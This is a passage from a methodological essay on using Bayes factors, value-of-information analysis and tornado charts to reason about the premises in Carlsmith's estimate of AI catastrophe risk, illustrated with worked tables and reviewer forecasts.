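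The feasibility premise shows why the evidence is so much weaker for the conclusion. Of the 10,000 futures sorted by Carlsmith's probabilities, about 514 end in the catastrophe and 9,486 do not. APS systems become feasible in 5,986 of those 9,486. A finding that bears only on feasibility is just as likely in these safe futures as in the catastrophic ones, so it can't distinguish them. It can only distinguish the catastrophic futures from the 3,500 in which APS systems don't become feasible, which are 37% of the futures without a catastrophe. This share is the value of (1 − p)/(1 − P) for feasibility.

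### Chan and Darwiche's bound

Chan and Darwiche proved a general limit on how much one input to a Bayesian network can affect a conclusion. A Bayesian network is a model made up of variables, the direct influences between them, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. A chain of premises is a simple example.

They began by testing software for adjusting such networks, and found that small changes to an input could have surprisingly large effects. In one example, somebody reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. The network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering (its probability before these observations) from 0.02 to 0.036 raises that answer to 0.65. The input rises by 1.6 percentage points and the answer by 15, but in log-odds both changes are 0.616.

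Chan and Darwiche showed that this is the largest effect possible. In a network of any structure, changing a single probability for a variable with two values shifts the log-odds of any conclusion by no more than it shifts the log-odds of that probability.

The formula for a chain of premises satisfies it. A product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors, so P is never greater than p, and (1 − p)/(1 − P) is never greater than 1. Their proof starts from a limit on the slope of the conclusion's probability, P(1 − P)/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.305 for the incentives premise. The actual slope, P/p, is 0.064. This is 21% of the limit, which matches the ratio calculated above.

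The bound lets a reader check someone else's claim without seeing the whole model. If a forecaster's total is 5.14%, and a finding with a Bayes factor of 4.75 for or against a premise changes only that premise's probability, the new total must lie between 1.1% and 20.5%. A forecaster who went from 5% to 30% after such a finding must have changed something else too. But for Carlsmith's product, this range is much too wide to replace the exact calculation, which gives 6.10% if the finding supports the premise and 2.94% if it counts against it.

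Some findings change several inputs, so the bound for a single change doesn't cover them. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) extend their network-adjustment methods to changes in several inputs at once.

### Keeping accounts

A reader can keep a running record of how evidence about one premise affects the total:

1. Write down the premise's probability, p, and its log-odds.
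2. Estimate the Bayes factor of the new evidence, assuming the earlier premises are true, and take its natural logarithm.
3. Add this weight to the log-odds to get the new log-odds, L, and convert them to a new probability, 1/(1 + e^(−L)).
4. Divide the new probability by the old one and multiply the total by the result.

The following findings about incentives are invented. First, a survey finds that companies prefer systems that plan. Then a trial finds that narrow tools do as well as planning systems at one important job. Finally, several large companies replace their narrow tools with planning systems.

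| Finding | Bayes factor | Weight | Log-odds | Premise | Factor on the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.386 | 0.800 | | 5.14% |
| Survey | 3 | +1.099 | 2.485 | 0.923 | 1.154 | 5.93% |
| Trial | 1/2 | −0.693 | 1.792 | 0.857 | 0.929 | 5.50% |
| Replacements | 5 | +1.609 | 3.401 | 0.968 | 1.129 | 6.21% |

The order in which the reader learns of the findings changes how much each one moves the total, but not the final total. The trial lowers the total by 7% here, but would have lowered it by 17% if the reader had learned of it first. The weight column is therefore the better guide to which finding was stronger.

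To estimate the weights, Good suggests dividing the evidence into pieces and checking one's judgements against each other. In this example, the reader could judge the odds of the premise directly in light of all three findings. The answer should be close to 30, which is the starting odds of 4 multiplied by the three Bayes factors. If it is 10, at least one of the judgements needs revising. Good also thinks it may help to imagine hearing the evidence in a different order.

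Some people will find it easier to state a new probability than a Bayes factor. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) compares two methods for evidence that doesn't settle a question. Jeffrey's rule, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, starts from a new probability for the claim. Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence starts from how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false.

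*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) explains that Jeffrey's rule assumes evidence changes the probability of a claim without changing the probabilities of other things given that the claim is true or given that it is false. In a chain of premises, the later premises therefore keep the same conditional probabilities. The paper also notes that when two claims depend on each other, the order in which one assigns them new probabilities can affect the result.

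People who disagree about a premise should share Bayes factors rather than new probabilities. A finding with a Bayes factor of 4.75 should raise the sceptic's probability for the incentives premise from 0.2 to 0.54, and her total risk estimate from 1.28% to 3.49%. If she instead copied the 0.95 of someone who had started at 0.8, she would multiply her odds by 76, as if the Bayes factor were 16 times larger.

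### Common errors

Weights of evidence can be added when they concern the same claim, but combining different premises requires adding the logarithms of their probabilities. Adding the premises' log-odds to get the log-odds of the conclusion is a serious mistake. For Carlsmith's six premises, that sum is 4.76, which corresponds to a probability of 99%, while the conclusion's correct log-odds are −2.92, or a probability of 5.14%. A premise with a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it would not change the mistaken sum, although it halves the conclusion's probability.

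Applying a premise's Bayes factor directly to the conclusion is also wrong. Multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 4.75 would raise Carlsmith's total to 20.5%, but the correct figure is 6.10%, because most futures without a catastrophe also fit the evidence.

Another error is to multiply a large change in log-odds by 1 − p to estimate the change in ln P. When p is 0.8, multiplying a weight of 1.56 by 0.2 gives a rise of 0.31 in ln P, which would bring the total to 7.0%, but even proof of the premise could raise it only to 6.42%. The shortcut fails because 1 − p shrinks as p rises, so the exact formula is safer for anything but weak evidence.

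Finally, readers can easily count the same evidence twice. Good notes that the weights of two findings add up when the findings are independent of each other both if the claim is true and if it is false. Two newspaper reports of one survey don't meet this condition, and the second may have no weight once the reader has seen the first. The starting probability can also include the evidence already. Carlsmith's 80% reflects his argument that systems able to plan would be useful, so a reader who starts with his figure and raises it for the same reason counts that argument twice.

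## Deciding whether to test a premise that is already likely

Anyone deciding whether to pay for a study of the incentives premise has to think about its possible results before there are any. One rule limits what they can expect. If A is the premise and E is a positive result, then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible new probabilities, each weighted by the chance of the result that would lead to it. Before a test, this average must equal the premise's present probability. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

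A reader shouldn't expect a study to make her more confident on average, because if she did, she should already be more confident. She can still expect the study to confirm the premise. But in that case, an unfavorable result must lower her confidence by more than a favorable one would raise it, so that the probability of each result multiplied by the size of the change it causes is the same.

### A worked test

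Suppose researchers test the incentives premise by comparing planning systems with collections of narrow tools on a wide range of jobs. The result is positive if the planning systems do clearly better, which happens 95% of the time if the premise is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Carlsmith's probability of 0.8 means the premise is true in 800 of 1,000 possible futures where APS systems are feasible.

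| | Premise true | Premise false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Negative result | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The test has an 80% chance of a positive result, which would raise the premise's probability to 760/800, or 0.95. It has a 20% chance of a negative result, which would lower the probability to 40/200, or 0.2. Carlsmith's total would rise to 6.10% in the first case and fall to 1.28% in the second, and the average weighted by the chance of each result is still 5.14%. The fall of 3.85 percentage points would be four times as large as the rise, but it is a quarter as likely.

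The negative result is also much stronger evidence than the positive one, because a true premise would fail this test only one time in twenty. Its Bayes factor is 16 against the premise, compared with 4.75 in favour for the positive result.

### How the false-positive rate changes a test

The false-positive rate is the chance of a positive result when the premise is false. The next table varies this rate but keeps the chance of a positive result at 95% when the premise is true.

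| False-positive rate | Chance of a positive result | Total after a positive result | Total after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 6.41% | 1.08% |
| 20% | 80% | 6.10% | 1.28% |
| 50% | 86% | 5.68% | 1.83% |
| 80% | 92% | 5.31% | 3.21% |
| 95% | 95% | 5.14% | 5.14% |

If the test would come out positive 80% of the time even when the premise is false, a positive result is only weak confirmation. That result is very likely, and it would raise the total risk estimate by less than a fifth of a percentage point. A study of how much companies spend on AI might be like this, since they could also spend heavily on narrow tools. A negative result would still cut the total by more than a third. If the 80% were 95%, a positive result would be equally likely whether or not the premise is true, so the test would be useless.

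Tests of a likely premise don't always offer a small possible rise and a large possible fall. Suppose researchers look for one kind of job that only planning systems can do. They have a 50% chance of finding it if the premise is true, but only a 1% chance if it is false. Overall, they have a 40% chance of success, which would raise the total to 6.39%. Failure would lower it only to 4.30%, because the search would often fail even if the premise were true. To have a real chance of a large fall, they need a test that would nearly always succeed if the premise were true and often fail if it were false.

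### When a result can change a decision

Decision analysts judge a test by how much it improves a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of resolving an uncertainty before choosing. That benefit is zero if every possible test result would lead to the same choice.

In a simple medical example, a doctor must decide whether to give anticoagulants to a patient who may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The lecture *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information* gives treatment a value of 0.990 if there is a clot and 0.992 if there isn't, and gives no treatment a value of 0.750 if there is a clot and 1 if there isn't. The two options are equally good when the probability of a clot is 3.2%, so the doctor should treat above that threshold. A test that can't move the probability across the threshold won't change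 the treatment.

A government considering costly precautions against AI catastrophe could reason in the same way. For simplicity, suppose that the precautions would prevent the catastrophe altogether, and that their cost is as bad as some particular probability of catastrophe. That probability is the government's threshold, and it takes the precautions if the total probability of catastrophe is higher. The table gives the value of the worked test at five invented thresholds, in percentage points of catastrophe risk. The last column gives the value of knowing for certain whether the incentives premise is true.

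| Threshold | Decision now (total 5.14%) | After a positive result (6.10%) | After a negative result (1.28%) | Value of the test | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Act | Act | Act | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3% | Act | Act | Don't act | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 5% | Act | Act | Don't act | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 6% | Don't act | Act | Don't act | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 8% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | 0 | 0 |

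With a threshold of 3%, the government considers acting as bad as a 3% risk. It would act now, and would still act after a positive result. After a negative result, it would accept a 1.28% risk instead of acting, a gain of 1.72 percentage points. The chance of a negative result is 20%, so the test is worth 0.34 points on average. Whether that justifies the test depends on what it costs.

If the threshold is 8%, no study of incentives can change the decision, because even proof would raise the total only to 6.42%. If the threshold is 1%, a negative result in this particular test wouldn't change the decision, but a more conclusive refutation would. Confirmation changes the decision only if the threshold is between 5.14% and 6.42%, and even then the gain is small.

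### Joining importance measures to decisions

Nuclear engineers' importance measures show how much the risk would change, but not whether that would change a decision. In *Deciding with Thresholds*, Borgonovo and Cillo (2017) address this with a measure called decision worth, which combines risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth with the present risk, the event's probability and the highest acceptable risk. Analysts in these fields often have an official limit on acceptable risk. For example, the astronaut office accepts a space mission only if the probability of losing the crew is below one in 1,000.

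One of their examples is a system that fails only if two independent components both fail. Knowing whether one component will fail is worth nothing if the acceptable risk is higher than the other component's failure probability. Carlsmith's argument has the same form if one treats the other five premises as a single component with a probability R of 6.42%. For a threshold t, the decision worth of a premise with probability p is then:

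- (1 − p) × t, if t is no higher than the total, P
- p × (R − t), if t is between P and R
- zero, if t is higher than R.

These formulas give the last column of the table. The value is highest when the threshold equals the present total, where the government is undecided and either answer would settle its decision.

Borgonovo and Cillo also prove that, when a failure requires two independent events, the less likely event has at least as much decision worth as the other. With a threshold of 5%, certainty about the alignment premise would be worth 3 points, against 1 point for incentives. With a threshold of 8%, certainty about the alignment premise would still be worth 1.94 points, because proving that premise would raise the total to 12.84%. Unlike risk reduction worth, which was infinite for all six premises, decision worth can distinguish between them.

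They also calculate an indifference probability, the value of the uncertain input at which the decision would change. For one of Carlsmith's premises, this is t/R. With a threshold of 3%, the government should stop taking precautions if the probability of the incentives premise falls below 0.47. With a threshold of 5%, the indifference probability is 0.78, so lowering the present estimate of 0.8 even slightly could change the decision. With a threshold of 8%, it is above 1, so no probability for the premise would change the decision.

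Unlike the ratio rule, these results depend on the other five figures. Suppose a reader accepts 0.8 for incentives, has a total of 10%, and would act on any total above 8%. A negative result in the worked test would lower her total to 2.5% and change her decision, so the test is worth running. It is worthless to someone with the same threshold and a total of 5.14%, because that total would stay below 8% whatever the result.

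Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018), in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance*, distinguish the parts of a system that matter most to safety from those that could change a decision to accept its design. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend information value partly because, unlike a ranking, it has an absolute meaning, such as how many euros it is worth to remove an uncertainty.

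### Which findings would move forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. The participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030.

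By the end, the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar AI evaluation organisation would find dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The near-term economic effects of AI, which are fairly close to Carlsmith's incentives premise, did not seem to be a strong crux.

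The institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), began with interviews asking 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would shift their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight sceptical superforecasters gave quick judgements on all of them. The researchers then drew up a shorter list and told the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven worried experts each answered a few questions from that list. The average extinction estimate was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts.

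For each question, forecasters gave the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction after a yes. The researchers then calculated how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. Scores range from 0%, for an uninformative answer, to 100%, for one as good as knowing whether AI causes extinction. They call this "value of information" too, but it measures changes in belief and involves no decision.

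With Carlsmith's figures, the same measure gives 2.5% for the worked test. It would give 5.8% for certainty about incentives and 24% for certainty about alignment difficulty.

The superforecasters' highest average score, 6.3%, went to a question about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people by 2050, followed by an ineffective response. They gave this a probability of only 6%. A question about AI systems cutting off many people from things like their money, voting or the internet by 2030 came second, at 3.6%. Most of that score came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the averaging rule, the same person should lower the estimate to 0.05% if it doesn't happen.

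This rule implies that the probability of extinction after a yes can't exceed the present probability divided by the probability of a yes. A yes with a probability of 0.005, for example, can multiply the present probability by at most 200. McCaslin and colleagues asked people in their survey to revise answers that broke this limit.

The question closest to the incentives premise was whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030. It scored 1.7% with the superforecasters and 0.6% with the experts. The experts' highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned, generally capable AI system by 2070. This agrees with Carlsmith's figures, where alignment is much more informative than incentives. But only five or six experts answered each of these questions, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

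The interviews seemed to produce better questions than selecting by popularity. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the study scored nine times higher on average than the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The sceptical superforecasters supplied these scores.

Both studies record opinions from before today's AI systems, and their 2030 questions are mostly still open. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative indicators and their effect on extinction risk. The institute has also asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about epidemics. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert thought certain AI milestones would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) is about the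 effects of automating AI research, where people still disagree about what existing measurements imply.

McCaslin and colleagues named the amount of labour their method requires as a main drawback. That amount may be falling. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and to determine the answers several months later. They did this to evaluate AI forecasters, so someone would still have to find out which questions of this kind would change an estimate of catastrophic risk.

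### Is confirmatory work wasted?

A study can be worth funding even if it will probably raise the total risk estimate by less than one percentage point, because its value also depends on less likely results. The test in the worked example has a one in five chance of cutting the total by three-quarters, and at a threshold of 3%, all of its value comes from that possibility. A positive result therefore wouldn't show that the test was pointless.

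The objection is stronger against repeating a test. After one positive result, the premise has a probability of 0.95. A second, independent test of the same kind has only a 9% chance of a negative result, and a negative result would lower the total risk estimate to 3.49%. At a threshold of 3%, the government would take precautions either way, so a single repeat would be worth nothing to it.

Research can also be useful without changing anyone's probability much. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked on a joint study with their opponents. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was more complicated. Some in this last group had learned when each side's theory holds. A trial of planning systems could likewise show which jobs create the incentive, even if it leaves the overall probability near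 0.8.

Confirming a premise also helps people working on later premises. Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty assumes strong incentives to build the systems in question. A positive result in the worked test lowers the chance that this assumption is false from 20% to 5%, so researchers can study alignment with less risk that nobody will have much reason to build those systems. Their work is still necessary, because studies of incentives cannot show that alignment is difficult.

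The order of research can also matter. At a threshold of 8%, the incentives test is worth nothing today. But if researchers first established that alignment is as difficult as the premise claims, and the other probabilities stayed the same, the total would be 12.84% and the government would take precautions. A negative result on incentives would then lower the total to 3.21% and reverse that decision, so the same test would be worth 0.96 points.

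## Drawing and reading a tornado chart of the premises

A tornado chart shows how far the risk estimate moves when the probability of each premise changes alone. Each premise has a horizontal bar that runs from the estimate at a low probability for that premise to the estimate at a high one. A vertical line marks the current estimate. The longest bar goes at the top and the shortest at the bottom, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado.

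The chart is a standard tool of decision analysis. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* contrasts it with the spiderplot, which engineering economists use to show more detail about fewer inputs. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) mentions tornado charts prepared to show the top managers of multinational companies which inputs need their attention. O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important* recommends the chart for settling arguments, on the grounds that a disagreement about an input near the bottom isn't worth more discussion.

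That advice is only as good as the low and high values behind the bars, and somebody has to choose those.

### How to draw the chart

1. Fix a baseline, such as Carlsmith's six probabilities and his total of 5.14%.
2. Choose a low and a high value for each premise.
3. Put the low value of one premise into the product, leave the other five at their baseline values, and write down the total. Do the same with the high value, then restore the baseline and go on to the next premise.
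4. Draw a bar between each pair of totals and sort the bars by length.

If the incentives premise ranges from 0.2 to 0.95, for example, its bar runs from 1.28% to 6.10%.

For a product of premises, a bar's length is the width of the premise's range multiplied by the slope, which is the product of the other premises. A wide enough range can therefore make up for a shallow slope, although SmartOrg, a decision-analysis firm, tells its clients that a factor ranks high only if both its uncertainty and its leverage are high. Suppose an author gives the incentives premise the range above and varies every other premise by only five percentage points either way. The incentives bar is then 4.8 points long and the next longest is 1.3, even though alignment difficulty and disempowerment have slopes twice as steep.

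*Tornado charts*, a user guide for the modelling program Analytica, lists four ways to choose the ranges: the same low and high values for every input, separate values for each, the same percentage change for all, or two percentiles of each input's probability distribution. O'Reilly's *How to Develop a Tornado Graph* uses the 10th and 90th percentiles for uncertain quantities, but sets yes-or-no inputs to success and then to failure. A premise is either true or false, so under O'Reilly's convention its probability would run from 0 to 1.

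### Carlsmith's premises under four uniform rules

The table gives the two ends of each bar, in per cent, under four rules that treat all premises alike. If a rule would raise a probability above 1, the bar stops at 1.

| Premise | 0 to 1 | ±10 percentage points | ±10% of its value | ±1 unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty (0.40) | 0 to 12.84 | 3.85 to 6.42 | 4.62 to 5.65 | 2.53 to 8.28 |
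| Disempowerment (0.40) | 0 to 12.84 | 3.85 to 6.42 | 4.62 to 5.65 | 2.53 to 8.28 |
| Feasibility (0.65) | 0 to 7.90 | 4.35 to 5.93 | 4.62 to 5.65 | 3.21 to 6.60 |
| Damaging failures (0.65) | 0 to 7.90 | 4.35 to 5.93 | 4.62 to 5.65 | 3.21 to 6.60 |
| Incentives (0.80) | 0 to 6.42 | 4.50 to 5.78 | 4.62 to 5.65 | 3.82 to 5.88 |
| Catastrophe (0.95) | 0 to 5.41 | 4.60 to 5.41 | 4.62 to 5.41 | 4.73 to 5.31 |

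Varying each premise's probability from 0 to 1 shows what the total would be if that premise were known to be false or true. Every bar starts at zero because the total is zero if any premise is false. According to Analytica, giving every input the same low and high values usually makes sense only when the inputs are very similar. Premises are an exception, since any of them can turn out true or false.

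When the chart varies each probability by ±10 percentage points, it shows how much the estimate would change if Carlsmith had misjudged that probability by ten points. This range is reasonable for a probability of 0.4 but odd for 0.95, because subtracting ten points triples the probability that the premise is false, from 0.05 to 0.15, and adding ten points would put the premise's probability above 1.

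Changing each premise's probability by 10% of its own value measures elasticity, which is the same for every factor in a product. Five of the six bars are therefore the same length, and the sixth is shorter only because its premise starts at 0.95 and a probability can't exceed 1. Pharmac's *Sensitivity Analysis*, guidance from New Zealand's drug-funding agency, treats elasticities separately from tornado graphs, which compare how much each input varies.

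A spider diagram would make the tie obvious. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) explains that this diagram plots the output against the percentage change in each input and can reveal curved relationships that a tornado chart misses. The lines for Carlsmith's six premises would all be straight and lie on top of one another, differing only in how far they extend to the right before the premise reaches 1.

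The log-odds rule shows which premise would change the total most if we got equally strong evidence about each. One unit of log-odds corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.7, just too weak to count as "positive" evidence on Raftery's scale. Under this rule, the longest bar is ten times as long as the shortest, compared with 2.4 times under the first rule.

Apart from the tie, all these rules rank the premises in the same order, from least to most likely, because their only input is Carlsmith's probabilities. Alignment difficulty is at the top because Carlsmith gave it a low probability, and its position doesn't show how uncertain that probability is.

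### Ranges from Carlsmith's reviewers

One way to get a different range for each premise is to use other people's estimates. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published twelve of these reviews, and nine of the reviewers gave a plain figure for each of the six premises. For each premise, the next table uses the lowest and highest of those nine figures as the range and keeps Carlsmith's number as the baseline. The left and right arms of a bar are the parts below and above the baseline total of 5.14%.

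| Premise | Reviewers' range | Total (%) | Left arm (points) | Right arm (points) | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 0.06 to 12.20 | 5.07 | 7.06 | 190 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 0.01 to 10.28 | 5.12 | 5.14 | 800 |
| Damaging failures | 10% to 90% | 0.79 to 7.11 | 4.35 | 1.98 | 9 |
| Feasibility | 25% to 90% | 1.98 to 7.11 | 3.16 | 1.98 | 3.6 |
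| Incentives | 20% to 90% | 1.28 to 5.78 | 3.85 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2.70 to 5.30 | 2.43 | 0.16 | 2.0 |

This chart instead shows how much disagreement among informed readers about each premise changes Carlsmith's total. No premises are tied any longer. Disempowerment ranks first because its range runs almost from 0 to 1, and damaging failures now ranks above feasibility, although Carlsmith gives both 65%.

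The philosopher David Thorstad has a large influence on the chart because he gave the lowest estimates for incentives, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He is sceptical that a loss of human power would be permanent, and wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power. His overall probability is 0.00002%. The next-lowest estimate for incentives is 50%, so without him the incentives bar would start at 3.21% instead of 1.28%.

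The chart also depends on which reviewers are included. The philosopher David Wallace put feasibility at 10%, but he is not among the nine because he gave no figure for the last premise. Including him would extend the feasibility bar down to 0.79%.

Health economists have the same trouble with extreme values. In *Tornado Diagrams Only Tell Us 5% of the Story*, Taylor and Davis (2024) looked at recent appraisals by NICE, the British body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost. All the appraisals varied inputs one at a time, and most gave results only for the two ends of each range. When a range is a 95% confidence interval, the reader sees only the outcomes at its unlikely ends. Taylor and Davis suggest also marking intermediate values, such as quartiles, and the points at which a decision would change.

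Drawing the bars between quartiles swaps the positions of incentives and feasibility. From the third-lowest to the third-highest reviewer, estimates run from 50% to 80% for incentives and from 55% to 75% for feasibility, which makes the incentives bar 1.93 points long and the feasibility bar 1.58. The incentives bar has no right arm because Carlsmith's 80% is already at the top of the range.

Vertical lines on the chart can mark decision thresholds. With the reviewers' full ranges, all six bars cross a threshold of 3%, so the reviewers' disagreement about any one premise could reverse the government's decision in the earlier example. Only the bars for disempowerment and alignment difficulty cross a threshold of 8%. Under the ±10-point rule, no bar reaches either line.

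### Short right arms and long left arms

When a premise's range runs from 0 to 1, the left arm shows how much refuting it would lower the total, and the right arm shows how much proving it would raise the total. A likely premise therefore has a long left arm and a short right one. Under the ±10-point rule, the chart doesn't show this difference because both arms are the same length, unless the increase is cut off at 1.

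Sorting the bars by total length also hides how little confirming a likely premise raises the estimate. In the 0-to-1 chart, the bar for the catastrophe premise is 42% as long as the bar for alignment difficulty, which makes the premise look moderately important in both directions. But its right arm, which shows the effect of confirming the premise, is only 0.27 points long, compared with 7.71 for alignment difficulty. Nearly all of the bar shows how much the estimate would fall if the premise were false.

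Sorting premises by total bar length can mislead, as the reviewers' ranges show. Feasibility ranks above incentives because its bar is longer overall, but incentives has the longer left arm. Someone looking for evidence that could lower the total would therefore do better to start with incentives, while someone looking for evidence that could raise it should start with feasibility, whose right arm is three times as long. An author can draw two charts, one sorted by each arm, or print both arm lengths beside the bars.

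On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so halving the total moves it as far to the left as doubling it moves it to the right. A bar's length depends only on the ratio of the premise's high value to its low value, because the other five premises cancel. Readers who agree on the high and low values for the incentives premise will therefore get a bar of the same length for it, even if they disagree about the other premises.

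The change of axis also alters the reviewers' ranking. Incentives, with a ratio of 4.5, moves above feasibility, with 3.6, and alignment difficulty moves above disempowerment because Thorstad's 0.1% is so close to zero. Whether the new ranking is better depends on the decision. Someone comparing the risk with a fixed cost needs percentage points, where it hardly matters whether the total falls to 0.06% or 0.01%.

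A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it can't show complete refutation. The bar for any premise that might be false, even one that is very unlikely to be, would run off the left edge of the page. Whoever draws the chart has to cut the bar off and mark it with an arrow, or use a low value such as 0.01 in place of zero.

### A second decomposition

Carlsmith's premises date from 2021, so a more recent argument is a useful check on the pattern. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He disagrees and lists five ways humanity might escape. He gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gives a 70% chance that roughly today's training methods will be enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment, and if they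 aren't, a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods will work. If those fail too, he gives a 60% chance that an alarming near miss will lead people to shut the technology down, and if they don't, a 20% chance that the AI will be unable to kill or disempower everyone.

Catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, so each premise is that one escape fails, and its probability is 1 minus the chance of that escape. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%, which matches his figure.

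| Premise | Probability | Total if certain | Total at ±10 points | Total at ±1 unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods don't align the agents | 0.3 | 8.64% | 1.73% to 3.46% | 1.18% to 4.65% |
| Better methods fail as well | 0.3 | 8.64% | 1.73% to 3.46% | 1.18% to 4.65% |
| No near miss leads to a shutdown | 0.4 | 6.48% | 1.94% to 3.24% | 1.28% to 4.18% |
| AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 0.8 | 3.24% | 2.27% to 2.92% | 1.93% to 2.97% |
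| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 0.9 | 2.88% | 2.30% to 2.88% | 2.21% to 2.77% |

If Yudkowsky and Soares made this reviewer certain of the two premises he already finds likely, that superintelligent agents are coming and that they would be able to kill everyone, his risk estimate would rise only to 3.6%. Making him certain of the other three instead would raise it to 72%. He disagrees with them mainly about alignment and warning signs. He thinks training will push AI systems strongly away from trying to take over, and that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would probably come first and provoke a ban.

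He gave his last premise a probability of 0.7, then raised it to 0.8 when he learned that an AI model could probably run on an ordinary PC. This increased his total risk estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%. If he had learned instead that no AI could overpower humanity, the estimate would have fallen to zero.

As with Carlsmith's argument, equal percentage changes no longer give equal bars when the chart lists doubts instead of premises. Raising and lowering each premise by 10% of its value gives five identical bars, from 2.33% to 2.85%. Doing the same to each chance of escape gives a bar from 1.99% to 3.20% for each of the two 70% chances, and one from 2.56% to 2.62% for the 10% chance.

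### Moving several premises at once

Statisticians have long criticised the practice of varying one input at a time. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni offer a geometric proof that it is inefficient. With two inputs, the possible combinations form a square, and moving one input at a time from the centre explores only a cross. The cross fits inside a circle that touches the square's sides and fills 79% of its area, leaving out the corners, where both inputs are extreme. The equivalent ball fills only 8% of the space with six inputs and 0.25% with ten. In a plain-language article for UABDivulga, *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli therefore claims that the usual method leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored when there are ten inputs. He estimates that 96% of the sensitivity analyses published in 2014 had this fault,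 and says the method is sound only for linear models.

The product of the premises' probabilities is linear in each one alone, but not in all of them together. If every one of Carlsmith's premises rises by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 1, the total is 12.7%, but adding the six right arms to the original estimate gives only 10.2%. If every premise falls by ten points, the total is 1.6%, but subtracting the six left arms gives an impossible −0.2%. The longest single bar for the same ten-point changes runs only from 3.85% to 6.42%, so it greatly understates the uncertainty in the total.

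*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) finds a similar effect in a small medical example. The probability of disease depends little on either of two test results alone, but rises steeply when both become more likely to be positive. Carlsmith's two 40% premises also reinforce each other. Proving either one adds 7.7 percentage points to his risk estimate, and proving both adds 27.

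Still, the criticism is less damaging here than for a climate or chemical model, whose behaviour at the corners may surprise the people who built it, because anyone can calculate a corner of a six-premise product in a few seconds. The more serious mistake is to read the chart as a measure of overall uncertainty. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sensitivity analysis, which compares the importance of the inputs, from uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

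One easy improvement is to repeat the one-at-a-time exercise from different baselines. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the Morris method, which does this from randomly chosen starting points. If an input's effect varies widely from one starting point to another, the effect probably depends on the other inputs. Here, the reviewers' estimates can serve as the starting points. Adding ten percentage points to the incentives premise adds 0.64 points to Carlsmith's total. It adds 4.8 points if the other five figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who is very worried, and 0.05 if they come from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher.

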